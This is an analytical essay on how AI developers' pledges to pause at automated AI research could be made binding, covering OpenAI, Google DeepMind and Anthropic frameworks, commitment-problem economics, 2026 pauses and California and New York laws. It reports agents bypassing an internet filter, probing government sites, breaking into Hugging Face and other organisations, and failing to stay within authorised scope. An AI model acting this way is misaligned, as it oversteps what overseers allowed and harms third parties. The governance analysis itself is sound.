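# Making pledges to pause at automated AI research binding through law, outside verification and contract

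## What a pause pledge says, and what would make it binding

A pause pledge is an AI developer's public promise to stop or slow a model's development or release when a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. Some developers have written triggers about AI research automation, which means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. This work ranges from helping with coding to running whole research projects without human direction. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement and each generation can speed up the next.

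OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains why automated AI research might call for a halt. A large acceleration in AI research could bring new capabilities and risks faster than the company's oversight could find and handle them, including the risk that people lose control of the system.

Pledges of this kind usually appear in a frontier framework, a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its most capable models. The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (which calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy). The companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, and the texts still let the developer set the condition for pausing, decide whether a model has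 met it, and rewrite the document afterwards.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out its general form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and if they are not, the developer delays deployment or development until they are.

Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability. His example is the ability to coach a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do that, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.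 Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, before any model reaches the tripwire.

The appeal of a conditional pledge is that people who disagree about when or whether dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. The pledge adds no burden for models that lack the dangerous capability. Karnofsky also saw voluntary adoption as a way to try out rules that regulators might later enforce, so this kind of pledge leaves open who enforces it.

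The main duty is to have the mitigations, and the pause is only the fallback. So somebody has to judge whether the model has the capability and whether the mitigations are good enough, and a convenient answer to either question means no pause.

### OpenAI's self-improvement levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the document, but it was still applying the version 2 thresholds in September. Those thresholds set a High and a Critical level in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

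A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This level specifically requires security controls, such as access limits, monitoring and outside security audits. A general rule also bars OpenAI from deploying any High model before its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI can continue developing the model.

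OpenAI defines the Critical level as "fully automated AI R&D" and gives two indicators of it. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement, comparable to the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the calendar time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about twenty weeks in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

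That is a real duty to halt, and more than most developers could be expected to volunteer, but both of its indicators have weaknesses. If each generation of models takes four weeks, three months of sustained speed-up covers three generations, so the lagging indicator would trigger a halt after much of the acceleration it is supposed to catch. A timely halt would therefore depend on the leading indicator, which comes with no test. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on a web forum, argues that if "superhuman" means something different in kind from the narrow superhuman performance that models already show, OpenAI owes readers the criterion.

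The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified its own Critical standard, which version 2 does not contain. A separate passage also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so writing the standard down would not be enough alone. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so the halt clause is partly a placeholder for rules the company had yet to write.

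No model has triggered the self-improvement clause, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, but the company has used a Critical threshold once, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, gives two reasons for a slowdown. Agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned run.

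On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and that the large run had restarted on 28 August.

This episode is evidence that voluntary pledges have some value. OpenAI slowed down before it had made a formal finding, and by its own account the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough. The company chose the date of both findings and when training could resume. It may have judged every step correctly, but the published sequence would look much the same if it had not.

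Outsiders had even less of a role in testing for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the released model, describes biology tests by SecureBio and cybersecurity tests by Irregular, both outside groups, but names no outside tester for self-improvement. In one of the self-improvement tests, the model tries to fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI reports as below its "indicative threshold" for High. OpenAI supplied the bugs, set the threshold and reported the score. The forum critique had found the same gap in the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5.

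### Google DeepMind's research levels

Google DeepMind words its triggers differently and attaches a different duty to them. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, contains two "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research.

A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Like OpenAI's lagging indicator, this trigger measures something that has already happened. A model reaches the automation level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. This trigger is arguably the clearest of the four, since it specifies whose work the model must automate and at what cost. It also sets a high bar. "Any team" seems to mean every team,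 so a model that could replace nine out of ten research teams would fall short.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for the model's weights at each capability level, using a scale from the research institute RAND. For acceleration, it recommends security level 3, which includes measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. For automation, it recommends security level 4, which may add isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security, with the caveat that the frontier AI field as a whole must adopt it.

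DeepMind does not promise to halt development. Its policy is an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's sense, but it includes little obligation to pause. It requires mitigations against misuse or misbehaviour of the model before external deployment and before high-risk internal deployment, but expressly exempts further development from this requirement. Security is a condition for further development, but DeepMind can meet it either by reaching the recommended level or by judging its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. A model that could replace any research team at Google could therefore stay in training as long as Google judged its weights to be secure enough.

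DeepMind's evidence for these levels will also come largely from inside the company. DeepMind says it may use information about its own progress at accelerating research, because no outside group is likely to put much more effort into this than it does. That is sensible, since a developer's own research logs are probably the best evidence, but nobody else can see them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomes several of the changes but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

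### The commitment problem

A firm can publish a pledge in good faith and still have good reason to break it later. Two classic works explain why.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated the ability to bind oneself as a source of power, and showed that everyone can lose when it is missing. In one of his examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, who would gladly promise never to identify him. But both know that the victim will have every reason to talk once he is free, so the promise is useless.

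Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general form of this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan that is best when it is made can stop being best when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected happens and the planner's aims stay the same. In their example, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People build there anyway because they know the government will protect the houses once they are standing.

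An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to a pause. Suppose a believable pledge is worth 10 to a firm, because customers, recruits and lawmakers reward it. The trigger for pausing has a one-in-five chance of being met. If it is met, the firm loses 30 by falling behind competitors if it pauses, or 5 through bad publicity if it breaks the pledge.

| What the firm does | Trigger never arrives | Trigger arrives | Average in advance |
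|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no pledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pledges, and would pause | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Pledges, and would continue | 10 | 5 | 9 |

A firm choosing in advance between a binding pledge and no pledge would take the binding one, which is worth 4 to it rather than 0. Without a binding pledge, the firm already has its 10 when the trigger arrives, and it will continue because pausing is worth −20 and continuing is worth 5. Outsiders can work through the same table, so they should give the firm no credit for its promise, and the firm then never gets the 10. It gets 0 instead of 4, and the public gets no pause.

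A breach saves the firm 30, so to change its choice, the penalty times the chance that outsiders can establish a breach must exceed 30. The penalty must be above 60 if that chance is even, and above 600 if it is one in twenty. A large penalty still achieves nothing if the firm can lose less by avoiding a breach some other way. If it can rewrite the pledge the week before and lose only 3, it will do that instead of committing a breach.

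With different numbers, the firm might keep its pledge. If rivals paused too, the lost ground might shrink from 30 to 4, and bad publicity alone would be enough to make the firm pause. If its leaders thought that continuing would expose the firm itself to an expected loss of more than 25, they would pause without any outside pressure. This may explain the Astra pause, which also lasted only two weeks. A pause that short sets a firm back much less than an open-ended one.

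Research automation makes the problem harder than most other triggers do. When a developer pauses because its model can give terrorists weapons advice, it delays a product to remove an ability it never wanted to sell. With research automation, the dangerous capability is also the one the developer wants. A model that met OpenAI's lagging indicator would be making the company's progress five times as fast as in 2024, so the pledge would require a pause just when the company had the most to lose by stopping.

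### Five questions for any mechanism

The example suggests five questions to ask of any arrangement meant to make a pause pledge binding: who defines the trigger, who decides that a model has met it, who may amend the pledge, what consequences a breach has, and who can enforce the pledge. The table gives the answers for the two frameworks considered only as voluntary documents, without the force of any statute or contract.

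| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the trigger? | The company | The company |
| Who decides that a model has met it? | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal group; the board of directors can reverse the decision | The company's internal governance |
| Who may amend the pledge? | The same people, by the same process | The company, with review by its corporate governance bodies |
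| What does a breach cost? | Internal "corrective action"; no stated penalty | No stated penalty |
| Who can enforce it? | Management and the board of directors | The company's internal governance |

OpenAI's internal group, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI states that company leadership appoints the group's members and chair, makes all final decisions, and can decide without the group's participation. Under the framework, only the board of directors can overrule management. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible".

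OpenAI's pledge relies on the company's own judgment at several points. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the threshold, based on test results and "holistic judgment", and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under a clause on marginal risk, it may also lower its requirements if it decides that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then say so publicly, assess that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has given public notice. The other conditions rest on its own assessment, although it promises to share information to support its claim that it is more protective than the rival.

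That clause was an amendment. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. The rule on halting changed as well. Karnofsky's primer quotes the older version, under which OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk, after mitigations, scored "high" or lower. In version 2, the halt depends on whether OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. It is hard to say which rule is stricter, since a determined company could satisfy either. For the commitment problem, it matters more that OpenAI could replace one with the other through its ordinary decision process.

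In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was revising the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. Kydland and Prescott would expect a planner to change the plan at this point. The changes OpenAI described were mostly tougher, with more monitoring and stricter isolation of training runs, and a text written in 2025 could hardly have covered what those runs would need. But the same power to amend would let the company loosen its rules later, and nothing in a voluntary framework permits tightening while preventing loosening.

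A voluntary pledge relies on reputation to deter a breach. Staff may object or leave, customers may go elsewhere, and lawmakers may lose patience. These consequences are real, but they depend on outsiders learning of the breach, and a company that judges its own threshold can avoid a visible breach by finding that the threshold has not been met. Money in escrow could secure the pledge, much as hostages do in Schelling's work, but neither framework provides any such security.

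OpenAI has since made a broader promise, with even fewer procedures for carrying it out. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a company post saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". The quoted passages tie that decision to human control and "informed democratic choices", but don't name anyone who would determine whether it is safe. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to recognise this problem. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports him writing that OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy might eventually have to become widely mandated standards, with a role for third-party auditors, governments or international bodies.

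## The case for keeping pledges voluntary and revisable

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer set out the general form of an if-then commitment, led the rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. He had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and started pushing for the change a month later.

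Karnofsky argues that a company that binds itself while its rivals do not may make the world less safe. He also thinks that promises about future AI systems are hard to get right, and that a bad promise distorts the safety work it was supposed to protect. He is defending a change that freed his employer from an expensive commitment, so some suspicion is fair, but the successive versions of the policy support part of his argument.

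### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version before the company rewrote the policy. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and it set two thresholds for AI research.

A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic would then need security good enough to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, a standard it called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level). It would also have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend).

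The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used in training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after the main training run were worth another 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). If the threshold was reached, Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights against state-level attackers.

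Anthropic also pledged to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would pause the training of any equally capable model until that security was in place.

But the promise was incomplete, because Anthropic had not yet said what ASL-4 would involve. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

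*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces this escape clause to the first version of the policy in 2023. The clause then covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic broadened it in the second version. The pause pledge therefore always depended on what rivals did, although many people thought it was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

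### Karnofsky's reasons for dropping the pause

A pause by one company delays a dangerous capability only while that company is ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer stops for two years and its nearest rival is six months behind. The rival reaches the capability after six months, then has it for eighteen months while the careful developer does not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) warns that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

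A two-year pause is a realistic example. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to secure weights against state-backed attackers in the time available, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect is similar. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky also expects that if Anthropic paused, some companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

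Karnofsky thinks a pause by a leading company could easily look like crying wolf, though it might alarm governments into acting. His reason is that there may be a long period in which a developer cannot show that its model is safe and nobody can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic's experience assessing chemical and biological weapons risks is some evidence for this. It switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after much work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

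Early thresholds have also needed revision. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives several examples. At first, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. After a year, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify them, and used the threshold to trigger more testing instead. It also extended its testing interval from three months to six, after finding that the shorter deadline made its teams test often at the expense of testing well. Anthropic introduced its AI research threshold in October 2024 and has changed it four times since, in March 2025 and in February, April and July 2026.

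If a contract had fixed any of those earlier wordings, Anthropic would now be bound by a definition it considers wrong. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether each new wording was better, since a company under pressure would also want a threshold its models are less likely to meet.

Karnofsky argues that a commitment to pause can make it harder to assess models honestly. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had reached AI R&D-5 could have forced Anthropic to stop, so the people assessing the model were under enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself.

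The lower threshold was also becoming hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. The timing looks bad, although Karnofsky had already been arguing for the rewrite for a year.

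He credits the old policy with getting many teams to cooperate on making models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) for weapons-related questions. He attributes this to a public goal that was demanding but within reach. He thinks the security goals worked less well because they focused effort on protecting model weights, possibly at the expense of duller improvements across the whole company. He would therefore keep public goals and drop the threat of a halt.

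These are good arguments against binding one company to a costly pause while its rivals stay free, but much weaker ones against binding all of them. Anthropic accepts this, writing in version 3.0 that its safety recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed every relevant frontier developer and decided which safety arguments were adequate.

The honesty problem also has two possible remedies. People at Anthropic had a reason to shade their findings because a finding would burden the company and because the company was judging itself. Karnofsky removed most of the burden. Anthropic could instead have kept it and let someone outside the company make the finding.

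### What the policy requires now

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security against state-level attackers is now an industry recommendation. The table shows how the AI research threshold and its consequences have changed.

| Version | AI research threshold | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | AI R&D-4: full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case on misalignment |
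| 2.2 (May 2025) | AI R&D-5: two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports; a delay only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of AI progress that is likely to accelerate further | As in version 3.0 |

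Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, defines "competitive cost" as within a factor of five. For the pace to count as doubled, progress in overall AI capabilities must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. "Double" refers to results, not to how much researchers get done. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain.

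Anthropic added the condition about further acceleration in July, after considering what to do if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be while the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. It decided that this would not count. If AI systems did most of the research at Anthropic but a shortage of chips held the overall pace steady, the company would not have crossed the threshold unless its models could also replace its entire research staff. Anthropic's rationale is that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the entry-level researcher standard in AI R&D-4 set a far lower bar, and nothing has replaced it. The affirmative case that went with it is gone too, as Williams and Freund point out, and its nearest equivalent is a recommendation to the industry.

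A duty to delay remains only in Appendix A, which deals with competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This duty lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

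Neither duty to delay covers an ordinary race, so Anthropic may carry on if one rival is close behind and has poor or unknown safety measures. This exception follows from the argument against pausing alone, so it is hardly an oversight, but it means that neither duty applies in the conditions Anthropic considers likely. Since April, the company has also said in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances, which it was already free to do. In version 3.4, it says that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but this is only a statement of intent.

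### Risk Reports and external review

Anthropic has replaced the pause with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must state whether Anthropic believes it has crossed its thresholds and why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The reports cover the models it has released and some that it uses only internally, including any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Covering internal models could matter a great deal, because a company could automate its research with a model that it never sells.

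The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, approve each report and any development plans that depend on it. If their case rests heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other developers already create, they also need explicit approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. Williams and Freund consider the reports a real advance. When they wrote in March, no other frontier company gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed.

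Anthropic must obtain an external review of a report only if it has concluded that the model covered is past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide whether the omissions go that far. So a heavily redacted report on a model just short of the threshold needs no review, and neither does a fairly complete report on a model that could replace the whole research staff.

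The Trust can get around these limits. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, it has been able to request a review of any report. Reviewers need its approval, and they may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family or romantic ties to its staff. They see almost everything in the report and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details.

The reviewers cannot stop anything, however. Anthropic ordinarily sends a report to the board and the Trust after the chief executive has approved it. It sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so an objection may arrive after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

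Karnofsky defended the narrow requirement on practical grounds. Few qualified reviewers have no ties to Anthropic's staff, and a company would struggle to rebut an unfair reviewer in public when the dispute concerns confidential details. He hoped that having a firm requirement later would push Anthropic to gain experience sooner, and conceded that the requirement should ideally apply at a somewhat lower threshold.

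Anthropic's answers to the five questions about who controls a pledge are close to OpenAI's. The company defines the trigger and decides whether a model has met it. The board approves amendments after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. It has issued four revisions since February, which strengthened some checks on the company and weakened others. The Trust gained powers in April. In July, Anthropic committed to disclosing every redaction, but it also stopped guaranteeing all regular-clearance staff a fully unredacted report and now promises one to at least 200 employees.

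### Whether a revisable pledge can earn trust

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its pledge but later came to favor it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and invoked the escape clause when the time came. Williams and Freund prefer that it dropped the pledge openly, because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to claim that it added little to the overall risk even when it added a lot.

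They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company can expect a public outcry if it breaks a promise to pause, but probably not if it publishes a report admitting to high risk. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without publishing the reports.

Their most useful suggestion is that Anthropic could have made more promises that are easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Little in Karnofsky's case counts against these. He objects to promises that might make a company lose its place at the frontier, and a staffing minimum would not do that.

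*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is less forgiving. Mowshowitz agrees that if Anthropic was not going to keep its promise, it did well to say so early, but he objects that people had relied on it. He cites an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and quoted the first version's commitment to pause whenever safety procedures fell behind. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

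Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes much of this. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the early text and many staff statements presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He also accepts that the policy helped recruit people who worried about safety.

In the earlier numerical example, a firm earns 10 from a believable pledge and can then rewrite it for a loss of 3. Something similar seems to have happened here, whether or not anyone planned it. The next pledge will presumably earn less. Mowshowitz now wants Anthropic to say "intending" instead of "committed".

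Mowshowitz and Karnofsky disagree most sharply about how outsiders should react when a company revises its commitments. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz answers that public anger was the enforcement mechanism. He seems right, because if outsiders reacted as Karnofsky would like, companies could loosen their commitments with almost no consequences. Karnofsky can fairly reply that revision was never easy, since the rewrite took a year of hard work. But that resistance came from inside Anthropic, and outsiders had no control over it.

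Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on published reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Even a badly drawn fixed threshold can give people a point at which to object.

Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

### The pauses of 2026

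Later that year, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work without any reported legal order. OpenAI, which had paused in August over Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, paused again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead ties the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

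According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks, for several weeks. It probably did so because of a disclosure a month earlier that its models had broken into real organisations because of misconfigured evaluations, as reported in Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

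| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Who decided | Part played by research automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for deployment (August) | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | OpenAI | None reported |
| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (September) | Agents evading an internet filter or probing government sites | Until OpenAI is confident that it has added enough safeguards | OpenAI | None reported |
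| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Failure to stay reliably within scope in internal tests | Shelved past the planned October date | OpenAI | None reported |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments (summer) | Probably the break-ins during its evaluations | Several weeks | Anthropic | None reported |

These cases are evidence that voluntary restraint is worth something. Companies in a close race stopped valuable work, and OpenAI did it twice in two months. Anthropic's pause also gives Karnofsky some support. None of the situations in Appendix A covers a security incident, so the company seems to have paused without a specific pledge requiring it. The pause probably falls short of what Mowshowitz asked for, since it lasted only weeks and affected only part of the company's training.

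These pauses are much weaker evidence about a pause for AI research automation. Most followed incidents in which an AI system had already gone somewhere it should not have, sometimes into other people's computers. Carrying on would have risked another break-in and legal and political trouble, so pausing was plausibly in the company's own interest. Successful research automation might not cause such an incident, and the company would want it to continue. Karnofsky himself does not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's, and nothing in 2026 has yet proved him wrong about research automation.

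### The White House Accord

The federal government has also chosen a voluntary model. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It has no legal force, though NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

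The accord partly meets Karnofsky's main objection, because six companies accepted the same terms together. Under its policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions only if it has strong evidence of what those precautions are. Outside audits could provide that evidence if the companies shared the results.

But all six signatories are American, so the accord does not cover rivals abroad. A company could also adopt all the reported measures and still decide for itself what would trigger a pause and whether a model had met that trigger. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but it would not give that person the power to make a company comply.

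## The case for laws that hold developers to their own published frameworks

California and New York have gone further than the White House accord by requiring the largest AI developers to publish a frontier framework and comply with it. This is an adherence duty, meaning that the law makes a company keep the promises it has chosen to make. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

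### Letting companies set the standard

A legislature that wanted to force a pause at automated AI research would first have to define the term, which the companies doing that research struggle to do themselves. Anthropic has had to revise its research threshold repeatedly, and a statute is much harder to revise.

If the law requires a company to follow its own framework, the state does not need to know the right threshold. The company sets the threshold using information that no legislature has, and the state only has to check whether the company kept to it.

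The duty also builds on existing company practice. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, records the legislature's finding that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

In a letter of support reprinted in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Anthropic argued that the bill would put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure and avoid prescriptive technical mandates. It said the law would let companies compete on equal terms, and warned that without it, competition could give them growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

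A law that holds developers to their own published frameworks partly meets Karnofsky's objection to binding one company while its rivals stay free, because the law covers every large developer. All of them have the same disclosure duties, but their duties to pause depend on what each has promised. OpenAI's framework contains a duty to halt development and Google DeepMind's does not, so the same law binds OpenAI more tightly.

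### How California arrived at SB 53

An earlier and stricter California bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, would have required developers to set up safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training a model. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would also have required annual independent audits, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

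Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to implement the group's recommendations. The legislature's analysis calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Legislators lightened SB 53 further before it passed. In September 2025, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and added a good-faith exception to the ban on false statements. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update a key definition and made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential. An earlier draft, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarises, required a protocol describing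 testing procedures "in specific detail", whereas the final law requires a framework describing how the company "approaches" the subjects it covers.

The cut that matters most for pause pledges removed an audit requirement. From 2030, an independent auditor would have reported every year on whether each large developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and would have sent a summary to the Attorney General. Without the auditor, the job of finding out whether a company followed its protocol falls mainly to the Attorney General and to employees willing to report their employer.

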